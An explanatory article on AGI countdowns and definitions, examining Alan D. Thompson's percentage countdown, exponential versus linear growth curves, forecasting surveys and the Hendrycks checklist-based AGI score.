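# Countdown Trackers for AGI, and Whether AI Progress Is Exponential or Linear

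## What a countdown to AGI claims, and what "exponential" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most abilities. Several people and groups publish countdowns to AGI, which are running numbers, usually percentages, for how much of the way there AI has come. In November 2026, Alan D. Thompson's *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (2026) stood at 99%. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, published that September by the market research firm Forrester, claimed that AGI already existed. Yet the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) named 2050, though the conditions attached to that date matter greatly.

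Estimates variously put AGI one percentage point away, already here, or twenty-four years off. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about how fast AI improves, but more of it comes from people using "AGI" to mean different things.

### Which humans, and which tasks

Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'*, traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, who used it to mean systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Hardly anyone noticed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in the early 2000s, when he and his collaborators wanted to distinguish their ambition from programs that could learn only a single task. Legg later defined AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Kahn rightly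 asks which things and which people this definition covers.

Definitions of AGI differ in which people they compare AI with. In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, and requiring it to match the median person on each of ten cognitive faculties. Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and their co-authors used a "well-educated adult" as their standard in 2025. An earlier DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI* (2023), compared AI with people skilled at the task. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, also prefers the comparison with skilled people, because employers do not hire at random. The choice of comparison can greatly change the result. Most adults cannot read French at all, so a program that reads it badly does better than the median adult but is still no use as a translator. A reader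 of Todd's essay objected that under all of these definitions, "human level" also depends on the tools and time the human gets. A mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one, and far more again with mathematical software.

Definitions of AGI also differ in which tasks they include. Thompson includes embodiment, the ability to perceive and act in the physical world through a robot body, which most other definitions leave out. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the definition used by the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict and too loose. AI might be doing remote office jobs well before it meets the definition's robotics requirement. But AI might also meet the definition and still be unable to do most of those jobs, because the definition doesn't cover long projects or new scientific insights.

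Companies have tended to define AGI in economic terms. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Kahn cites reporting that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, a test that does not measure cognition.

| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Robot body |
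|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Median human | Practically every field | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Median adult with at least secondary education | Ten cognitive faculties | No |
| Hendrycks and co-authors, 2025 | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2023 ("competent AGI") | Median skilled person | Wide range of non-physical tasks | No |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Not stated |
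| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No |
| Forrester | No human yardstick | Learning new skills, collaborating, building software tools | No |

Few definitions specify whether a single system must have all the required abilities. Thompson accepts abilities that different systems have shown separately. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) is stricter, at least when the claim is about a named model. When OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous mathematics problem, the society pointed out that the solution came from a different, more capable internal model and so could not simply be credited to GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had just released.

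### The declarations of 2026

Several announcements in early 2026 claimed that AGI had arrived. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, argued that current AI systems qualify solely because they are general. Sequoia Capital's *2026* (2026) described agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, as functionally AGI. In March, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. Fridman had proposed an odd test, whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang noted that the test didn't require the company to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, he said there was zero chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia.

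Huang again claimed that AGI had been reached on 6 September, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, posting "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the AGI era was beginning, but let readers decide whether the last, current or next model marked it. ASCII's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reprints both posts. Neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained about this within hours. AGI Society checked the claims a few days later and noted that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

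Forrester deserves more credit, because its analysts wrote their criteria in August 2025, before there was a model to fit them to. They found that Astra builds its own software tools, learns within a single session but forgets afterwards, and has only limited ability to collaborate. They also accuse critics such as Marcus of raising the bar for AGI towards superintelligence, and they are partly right. But Forrester declared only the lowest of its own four stages, in which a system works within a specific domain under close supervision. A system confined to one domain is close to what Legg's term was coined to exclude.

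In spring 2026, before Astra, Todd reviewed the better-known definitions of AGI and concluded that AI met none of them because, although it was superhuman at some cognitive tasks, it was still worse than almost anyone at managing a job that takes more than a couple of days. Toner (2026) would drop the term AGI, since people now understand it to mean entirely different things. Some in the industry have already moved on to "superintelligence". In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was arriving. *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (News, 2026) explains that he meant systems that could outperform the best humans in virtually every field.

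### What the 2050 forecast says

The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of 2050 is easy to misquote because it is conditional. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. The institute also asked when this agreement would come, assuming it does. The experts' median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Someone who held the experts' median answers would therefore put about 40% on agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

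An AI could meet most of the other definitions in the table and still fail this one. The system must be on sale, must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and must cost no more than five times the human labour it replaces. In a footnote to its own summary, the institute instead describes the threshold as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

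The 2050 forecast may still be too late. The panel answered before Astra existed. The same survey asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it more. Eighteen months is a short record for correcting a forecast that spans decades.

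Definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. This definition requires at least as much skill as the institute's. The two forecasts are decades apart for nearly the same endpoint, mostly because the forecasters expect different speeds of progress.

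### Three claims inside one percentage

A countdown to AGI needs an endpoint, a unit of distance and a way to measure the current position. The endpoint is set by the definition of AGI, and changing that definition changes the countdown even if AI systems stay the same. The endpoint can also be something other than AGI. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists half a dozen events that people date when they talk about AI timelines, from the automation of AI research to human extinction.

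The unit is harder to identify. Percentage points on a checklist, unlike kilometres on a road, may not all be the same size. If nine of ten items are ticked, "90%" is a correct count even if the tenth takes longer than the other nine together. A reader who takes 99% to mean that AGI is nearly here is assuming that the last percentage point is no bigger than the rest. The publisher has to support that assumption with more than the count itself.

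To set a countdown's current position, some publishers rely on one person's judgement of the news, and others use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which AI models are scored. Benchmark scores depend partly on how the test is run. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, when the organisers ran it with their standard software, and 99.9% on the same puzzles when they used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The organisers also warned that even a full score would not prove AGI.

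Huang's post gave a position and an implied endpoint, but no distance. The 2050 forecast gives an endpoint and a date. Of the three, only a countdown gives a distance already covered, so people are tempted to use it to calculate a speed and then an arrival date. To do that, they also need to know the shape of the progress curve.

### Four shapes of growth

In ordinary speech "exponential" means fast, but in mathematics it means that a quantity is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period, however small the factor. A savings account at 1% a year grows exponentially and takes about seventy years to double. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential, then growth begins to slow at an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling.

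| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 10) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Exponential (multiply by 2) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Superexponential (multiply by 2, then 3, 4, 5, 6) | 10 | 20 | 60 | 240 | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| S-curve (ceiling of 100) | 10 | 20 | 36 | 56 | 74 | 87 |

All four rows begin 10, 20, so nobody could tell them apart from two readings, and with noisy measurements it may take many more. The S-curve is especially easy to mistake for an exponential. Its steps are 10, 16, 20, 18 and 13, so it speeds up much as an exponential does until the halfway mark and slows only afterwards. A percentage capped at 100 cannot follow the exponential row for long, because the entry after 80 would be 160.

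Exponential growth has the formula x(t) = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value and r the continuous growth rate. To find the doubling time T, set x₀e^(rT) equal to 2x₀. The starting value cancels, which leaves rT = ln 2, and so

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r.

For a quantity that grows by a fraction g in each period, r is ln(1 + g). The doubling time doesn't depend on the starting value, so an exponential quantity takes as long to go from 10 to 20 as from 10,000 to 20,000. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives an example relevant to AI. A quantity that doubles every four months doubles three times a year, so it grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two.

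Charts of such quantities usually have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the gap between 10 and 20 is as wide as the gap between 40 and 80. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln x(t) = ln x₀ + rt, the equation of a straight line with slope r. The base-10 logarithms of the table's exponential series (10, 20, 40, 80) are 1.00, 1.30, 1.60 and 1.90, which rise by 0.30 each time. Those of its linear series (10, 20, 30, 40) are 1.00, 1.30, 1.48 and 1.60, which rise by less each time, so the line flattens. Superexponential growth curves upwards on the same axis. A straight line on a chart of AI progress can therefore mean exponential growth, if the axis labels show a logarithmic scale, or linear growth, if they show a linear one.

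### Exponential in which quantity, over which period?

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in December 2026 that progress had accelerated during the year and would accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He did not name a quantity to plot. People who chart AI progress have to choose one, usually the length of the tasks that frontier models (the most capable at a given date) complete, their combined score on many benchmarks, or the revenue they bring in.

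The choice of measure can change the shape of the curve. According to Wiblin, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about forty benchmarks into one score, rose at a roughly constant pace from 2022 to 2024, then faster from September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Task length therefore grew exponentially and then at a faster exponential rate, while the index rose in a straight line and then in a steeper one, even though both measures cover much the same models and years. The period also matters, because a chart that ends in mid-2024 shows neither change of pace.

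Whether AI progress is exponential or linear therefore depends on which quantity is measured and over which period. An exponential trend in one quantity can also give a later date than a linear trend in another. Lifland and colleagues estimated when AI will be so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They extended AI's "research taste", roughly its judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, in a straight line and got July or September 2027. When they extended the productivity gains that AI company staff report along an exponential curve, they got mid-2028.

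## Alan D. Thompson's conservative countdown

Alan D. Thompson, an Australian AI consultant, publishes the best-known personal countdown on his website, LifeArchitect.ai. He has a degree in computer science with psychology, spent a decade researching human intelligence and chaired the gifted families committee of Mensa International, the society for people with high IQs. He also writes a newsletter on AI and speaks at corporate events.

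*Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* consists of a percentage, a definition of AGI, a table of human abilities and a log of well over a hundred dated entries. Thompson dates the page from 2020, so he must have chosen its earliest values in hindsight. He gave 10% to all the foundational research of the twentieth century and raised the number to 20% for the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. He last updated the page on 11 November 2026, and it still showed 99% on 25 November.

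### An average human with a body

Thompson defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average (median) human, and adds embodiment as what he calls a slightly stricter requirement. He makes this target less clear by also describing AGI as understanding the world at least as well as any human in practically every field, which he then shortens to "as good or better than a human in every aspect". A machine that met this description would have to match experts, a level Thompson reserves for artificial superintelligence (ASI). His longer definition of AGI is therefore at least as demanding as his definition of ASI. He relies on the average human when he defends the countdown, and that is the fairest definition to hold him to.

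He describes this average human as a 30-year-old woman from India who works as a product manager (or in agriculture or medicine), speaks two languages, will read 700 books in her lifetime and can keep about seven items in working memory. Her IQ is around 100 and her SAT score around 1050 out of 1600. She can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but cannot build a house. The description is statistically loose, because the SAT is an American university entrance exam whose midpoint reflects only the people who take it, and very few people anywhere are product managers. It is more useful for showing what a machine need not do to count as AGI, such as build houses or prove theorems.

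Thompson turns the sketch into a table of fifteen abilities. Seven are cognitive, including truthfulness, and six are perceptual: sight, hearing, taste, touch, smell and proprioception (the awareness of where one's body parts are). The last two are making coffee and assembling furniture, which a robot has to do without pre-programming. He gives each ability a tick or a cross year by year, starting with GPT-4.

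The percentage cannot be a simple count of those ticks. Thompson has never ticked taste, so if all fifteen rows counted equally, the most he could reach is 14/15, or 93%. To get 99%, he must give taste and everything else still missing a combined weight of one percentage point. He publishes no weights that would explain this.

One of his readers objected to the body requirement by citing Stephen Hawking, who lost the use of his body but none of his intelligence. The reader argued that putting a language model into a robot makes it more useful but no smarter. Thompson replied that intelligence includes dealing with new situations, some of them physical, and that the major IQ tests for children involve handling blocks and other objects. He also pointed out that Hawking had more than two decades of full physical ability before his illness weakened him. This last point shows at most that a person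 needs a body to *develop* intelligence, and language models develop differently. But a definition of AGI doesn't have to be a theory of intelligence. Much of what average people do all day is physical, so anyone who wants to know when machines will be able to do it needs a definition that includes physical tasks.

### Three anchors and a cup of coffee

Thompson ties three points on his scale to specific abilities. Around 50%, an AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, a formula he takes from the AI company Anthropic, with an emphasis on truthfulness. Around 60%, a language model should control a robot body that moves and handles objects autonomously. Around 80%, a robot should pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test by walking into an unfamiliar house, working out how to use the tools there and making a cup of coffee from scratch. He had set at least the 60% requirement by March 2023, when the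 countdown was at 48% and he noted that language models still had no bodies and that the countdown required one to reach 60%.

The coffee test began with a prediction by Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, that each robot would be good at a single task and that none would ever make coffee. Charcoal Design quotes the interview in which he made it, and Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, dates it to 2007. A participant in a project to draw up a roadmap for AGI then turned the prediction into a test, and Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* describes the set-up. The robot starts outside the door of a typical house or apartment and must find the doorbell or knocker, or simply knock, before going to the kitchen.

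The proposer called this task a *pons asinorum* for embodied AGI, after the early theorem in Euclid that weak students could not get past. The phrase suggests an early hurdle, but Thompson puts the test four-fifths of the way through his countdown. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* (2009) presents the test as a special case of a much wider one from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted to judge machines by whether they could do the jobs people are employed to do.

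The Queensland Brain Institute describes the coffee test as a well-known benchmark in robotics. It says the test is hard because modern robots are agile enough but bad at making sense of their surroundings. Thompson's version is too loose to be a benchmark in the strict sense, because he doesn't say how many kitchens the robot must try, how often it must succeed or who judges. A robot that succeeds once in a company's video could pass, as could one that succeeds in nineteen homes out of twenty.

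### The series so far

Thompson repeats the current percentage beside many entries that didn't change it, and marks others "INFO". The table below lists ten of the entries or months in which the percentage rose.

| Date | Before | After | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 10% | 20% | Google researchers publish the Transformer |
| November 2020 | 20% | 30% | GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI |
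| May 2022 | 31% | 39% | Gato, a DeepMind model that plays video games, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm |
| March 2023 | 42% | 48% | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | 61% | 64% | DeepMind researchers use a language model to find new results in mathematics |
| September 2024 | 76% | 81% | o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| December 2024 | 84% | 88% | o3, its successor |
| April 2025 | 92% | 94% | The robot maker 1X shows its humanoid NEO working autonomously in a home |
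| January 2026 | 96% | 97% | Google and Boston Dynamics announce plans to combine Google's robotics models with the Atlas humanoid |
| September 2026 | 98% | 99% | In this month Thompson calls the coffee test "fulfilled at scale" |

The number rose by 25 points during 2023, 24 during 2024 and 8 during 2025, and by 3 in 2026 up to November. In an October 2023 press release, *Artificial general intelligence is here* (PRWeb, 2023), Thompson called AI progress exponential rather than linear. The slowdown in his own series since then doesn't refute him, because the later points may be harder to reach. For the same reason, readers can't use his chart to measure the speed of AI progress.

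The evidence behind the steps has changed too. Up to the end of 2024, the larger steps were based mostly on language models and their exam results. Since then, most have been based on robots, several of them on company demonstrations or promises. Thompson added two points in April 2025 based on a video from 1X and a statement by the company's vice-president of AI that its robot NEO had become a lot more reliable. He added one point in January 2026 for a partnership, before the log recorded any joint result from it.

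### How an announcement earns a point

Thompson alone judges how much closer each announcement brings AGI. He records a new percentage for it, usually with his reasons and links to the sources, but he has not published a scoring rule that others could apply. In February 2024 he gave four points to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, because OpenAI described it as a step towards models that understand and simulate the physical world. No row in his table of abilities involves making videos. In July 2026 he gave one point to a model that controls an entire humanoid robot, which is much closer to the abilities in the table.

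He gave five points to o1 in September 2024, after it scored 100% on his own set of prompts, which he had made difficult for frontier models. No model had managed more than two of the five questions in the latest version, and he hadn't expected any to solve it for a long time. He wrote that he would be re-evaluating his life's work. He also cited o1's 78.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. Later he added that o1 would qualify for Mensa based on its score in the American law school entrance test. All of this evidence comes from written tests, and most of it concerns abilities well above those of the woman in his sketch.

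Thompson raised the countdown from 97% to 98% for Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind's robot model of July 2026. He listed its success rates, including the low ones. It succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in, 40% at sealing a ziplock bag and 45.7% at picking objects up from the floor. Relating these results to his endpoint, he explained that screwing, precise insertion and reaching to the floor are the core motions of assembling furniture, but that 36% is below the reliability of a median human, so the IKEA test stayed open. This entry shows the countdown at its best, because a reader can see which ability he had in mind, how well the robot performed and why he added only one percentage point.

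Thompson did not advance the countdown for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He logged OpenAI's reported scores, including 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. He wrote that the countdown still required adaptive learning (the ability to go on learning after training), dexterity in robots and better senses. His decision is defensible because the average person cannot do research mathematics, so a machine that improves at it comes no closer to matching the average person.

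By the same reasoning, o3 should have earned nothing in December 2024, but Thompson gave it four points and listed the same kinds of result, 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and 25.2% on an earlier set of FrontierMath problems. He seems to have changed his practice in mid-2025. That July he left the number alone for xAI's Grok 4 "until further average human-like capabilities" appeared. Models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad the same month and also earned nothing, though DeepMind's silver-medal standard had earned a point a year earlier. The newer practice fits his definition better, but he didn't remove the points he had awarded under the older one.

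His treatment of adaptive learning is harder to follow. In November 2025 he raised the number from 95% to 96% for Nested Learning, a Google DeepMind design for models that keep memorising while in use, and called it a major paradigm shift. In April 2026 researchers from ByteDance and Peking University published In-Place Test-Time Training, which lets a language model adjust some of its own weights as new information comes in. Thompson called this a significant step but only a "stepping stone", and did not raise the number. He may have had sound technical grounds for ranking one design above the other, but he states no threshold that separates them, and someone else could easily have scored the two papers the other way round. His table also has no row for learning, though he now names it as one of the main things missing.

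Thompson also left the number unchanged after a humanoid robot's half-marathon, a Turing test in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, and a driving test.

### The number ran ahead of its anchors

The anchors are the easiest part of the countdown for an outsider to check. Thompson reached 50% in June 2023 with an entry on a Harvard technique for steering language models towards truthful answers, which matches the theme of the 50% anchor. But he did not say the truthfulness anchor had been met until October 2026, when the countdown was already at 99%.

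Thompson's countdown passed 60% in December 2023, when he raised it from 56% to 61% for Google's Gemini Ultra. The 60% anchor requires a robot body, but he mainly cited the model's score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, along with its ability to handle images, sound and video. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4%. In the same entry, Thompson gives the average human's score as 34.5%, which he labels AGI, and the expert's as 89.8%, which he labels ASI. He therefore added five points towards AGI for a gain at expert level, when GPT-4 was already far above the average human.

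Some robots did run on language models by then. Two months earlier, he had given a single point to a project that connected ChatGPT to Spot, the robot dog from Boston Dynamics. If that project met the anchor, the number should have reached 60% in October.

The 80% anchor, the coffee test, is the clearest case. The countdown rose from 76% to 81% with o1, a text model that could not do physical tasks. That month Thompson also wrote that 1X's NEO robot had walked into an unfamiliar house and made filter coffee from scratch, but he put a question mark after the claim that it had found its way around the tools, and he filed the entry under INFO, with no points. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* marks the coffee test as not passed in both 2024 and 2025. It lists the test as fulfilled at scale only in September 2026, two years after o1, when the countdown was 18 points higher.

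His table and notes are inconsistent in other places. He ticks furniture assembly for 2026, but in his November notes he calls it open. He also ticks touch, which the table defines as detecting temperature, texture and pressure, but he describes texture and temperature as still open.

Thompson says "around" for each anchor, which allows for a few points of slack but not a gap of two or three years. An anchor is informative only if the countdown doesn't move past it until the milestone is reached. Someone who checked the countdown in late 2024, saw 83% and consulted the list of anchors would have concluded that robots could make coffee in strangers' houses, which Thompson did not believe.

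### What the log gets right

These checks are possible only because Thompson publishes his record, with dates, reasons and links. Most people who declare that AGI is near, or already here, leave no comparable record.

He also appears to leave old scores unchanged. A March 2025 copy of *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* has the same percentages for earlier milestones as the November 2026 version. He does edit the list, though not in ways that change the shape of the series. The later version adds an entry dated December 2024 for a smell-detecting app and omits a November 2023 note in which he dismissed rumours about an OpenAI project called Q*. He marks the entry for OpenAI's GPT-4o as amended but doesn't give the original figure.

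Thompson has also held to his endpoint. In March 2026, Jensen Huang and Mark Gubrud, who coined the term AGI, both declared that it had been achieved. Thompson recorded their statements and left the number at 97%. He did the same in May, when Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks said he thought we already had AGI. Without the body requirement, Thompson could have declared AGI achieved long ago.

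Thompson has applied his definition of AGI less strictly elsewhere. In his October 2023 press release, he announced that AGI was already here because GPT-4 and similar models exceeded the level of an average human, but a few paragraphs later he put the countdown at 55%. These statements are compatible only if he required AGI to have a physical body when he set the percentage but not when he wrote the headline.

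### Superintelligence at 97%

The written exams no longer move the countdown, but they do count towards a second list. In *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)*, Thompson (2024) lists fifty signs of superintelligence, from the first major new mathematical proof to faster-than-light travel, and marks each as not achieved, partially achieved or achieved. He now updates this list more often than the countdown.

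He also proposes a shortcut for recognising a superintelligent system: it must score above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and above 90% on GPQA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 met both conditions in February 2026, with 53.1% and 91.3%. Thompson wrote that people would probably come to view it as an early ASI model, though one without continual learning. His AGI countdown stood at 97% at the time. On his scales, a model could therefore show early superintelligence before any machine had matched an average person, because it can meet the ASI conditions by answering written questions, while AGI requires a robot that can assemble a bookcase.

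Thompson keeps retracted entries visible in his superintelligence log, and he could do the same in the countdown. In November 2026, he recorded that AI agents had found an unknown Maya site in Mexico. When it turned out that archaeologists had already mapped the site in a 2025 paper, he marked the entry as withdrawn and explained the mistake instead of deleting it.

### Inside the final 1%

In September 2026, with his countdown at 98%, Thompson announced that no public text-only benchmark remained on which average humans reliably beat frontier models. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 86.6% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations, on which nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Nine people are a small sample for a three-point lead, but even if the model only matched them, the gaps that now matter to his definition of AGI are the ones he named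 in embodiment, adaptive learning and sensory grounding.

The number has gone up by one since then, so the last point must cover everything still missing. According to his notes, that includes assembling furniture, learning continually, feeling texture and temperature, and tasting. Robots are improving at several of these but remain unreliable. T-Rex, a system from Berkeley, Nvidia and Stanford researchers that gives robot hands a sense of touch, succeeded in 65% of attempts across twelve tasks such as moving eggs and turning pages. GEN-1.5, from the company Generalist AI, can learn a new manual task from a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Across ten tasks, it succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration and 83% after further training on five minutes of data.

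Success rates like these are less impressive when a job has many steps. Suppose a piece of furniture needs twenty screws, the robot drives each one correctly nine times out of ten, and any failure ruins the job. It would finish about one piece in eight, since 0.9²⁰ is roughly 0.12. A real robot can often try again, so its odds would be better, but it would also have to read the instructions, hold the panels straight and notice when a panel was in backwards.

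Thompson once expected this stretch to be short. In February 2025, with the countdown at 88%, he wrote that it would reach 100% as soon as the combination of multimodal models and humanoid bodies "comes to life". He raised it to 90% that month, after the company Figure showed humanoids picking up unfamiliar household objects using a model that combined vision, language and movement. In March he raised it to 92% for Gemini Robotics, which Google was preparing for humanoids with the robot maker Apptronik. He had given Gato eight points in 2022 for abilities that included stacking blocks with a robot arm, but he now leaves one point for assembling flat-pack furniture, lifelong learning, taste and most of touch combined.

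## Scorecards and clocks: other ways to reduce progress to one number

Thompson decides himself what each percentage point is worth. The main alternative is a checklist with published weights, which lets readers see where a model gained and lost points. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents such a checklist and adds the results into an AGI score from 0 to 100%. It scores GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%.

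The paper has 33 authors with very different views of AI. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited researchers; Gary Marcus, the critic who objected to Jensen Huang's announcement; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and leading proponent of the theory of intelligence behind the checklist.

### A checklist borrowed from intelligence tests

Hendrycks and his co-authors take a well-educated adult as their standard and use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities, to turn that standard into tests. Researchers built the map with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's results rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, both tasks probably draw on a shared ability. The theory puts dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad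 ones above them and general intelligence at the top. Most major IQ tests have followed it, openly or implicitly, since around 2000.

The checklist has ten domains based on the broad abilities, each worth 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems predicts results on other mental tests well, which might justify giving it more weight, but they doubt that the same holds for AI systems.

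Each domain consists of smaller tasks, most of them worth one or two points. A model earns two points for common sense if it exceeds 85% on a benchmark of everyday physics and 80% on one of everyday moral judgement, and none otherwise. It earns two points for science if it gets top marks in any two of the American Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which secondary-school students take. The authors test induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, with two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a visual pattern. A model that does worse than the median person gets no points, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets one, and one above that gets two. The authors run this test once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions, for a maximum of four points.

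The tests of long-term memory storage have a stricter set-up. The tester gives the model something to learn, such as names to go with faces, a cipher or a 3,000-word story. After the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, the tester opens a new session, switches off external tools and asks the model about what it was given. Without the new session, the model could look up the answer in its context window, the material it can take into account at one time.

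The score still involves judgement. The authors usually treat a benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise graders to rephrase questions in case a company trained its model on the test. They accept that different graders may reach different totals. Outsiders can't repeat the induction test exactly, because the puzzle sets are private. But two graders who disagree about GPT-5 can find the task they disagree on, which Thompson's readers usually can't do.

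### Where the 27 and the 57 come from

| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and spelling up to long documents and essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, inferring what other people believe | 0 | 7 |
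| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Finding ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
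| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of the 30 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Vision and hearing account for another 10, and GPT-4, as tested, had neither. The retrieval score didn't change, because both models could produce ideas quickly but often made up facts. The speed score didn't change either. Both models read, write and calculate fast, but GPT-5 is slow with images and sound, and often takes a long time to answer when it reasons at length.

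A model can have some ability and still get a zero in the table. GPT-4 could solve some reasoning problems, but not well enough to reach any of the thresholds, so it scored zero. A model can therefore improve for some time without gaining a point and then gain several at once.

The zero for memory storage is harder to dismiss, since GPT-5 failed all three parts of the domain: linking new facts, remembering stories and events, and reproducing things exactly. Developers work around this by putting a long record of earlier work into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

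GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model, but the project website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Todd guessed in spring 2026 that GPT-5.4, running inside software that lets it act as an agent, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would not reach 100%. Two later entries in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* relate to GPT-5's largest gaps. In October 2026 Google Research described a system that moves new information from short-term memory into its long-term parameters during an offline "sleep" phase. The system learned two rare languages, one after the other, and retained both. This ability is close to what the memory domain tests, but it was shown in a research system rather than a product.

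The other entry concerns Gemini 4 Argon, Google's latest frontier model. On one knowledge test, it answered half the questions correctly and gave false answers to 15% of the rest, or about 7.5% of the total. The AGI score requires false answers to less than 5% of a different set of questions, so Argon might come close to earning points that GPT-5 missed.

### When strengths hide gaps

Adding up the domain scores lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another. The paper acknowledges this problem, comparing the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. It warns that a model could score 90% with no long-term memory storage and still be badly impaired by what amounts to amnesia, so it recommends reporting all ten scores along with the total.

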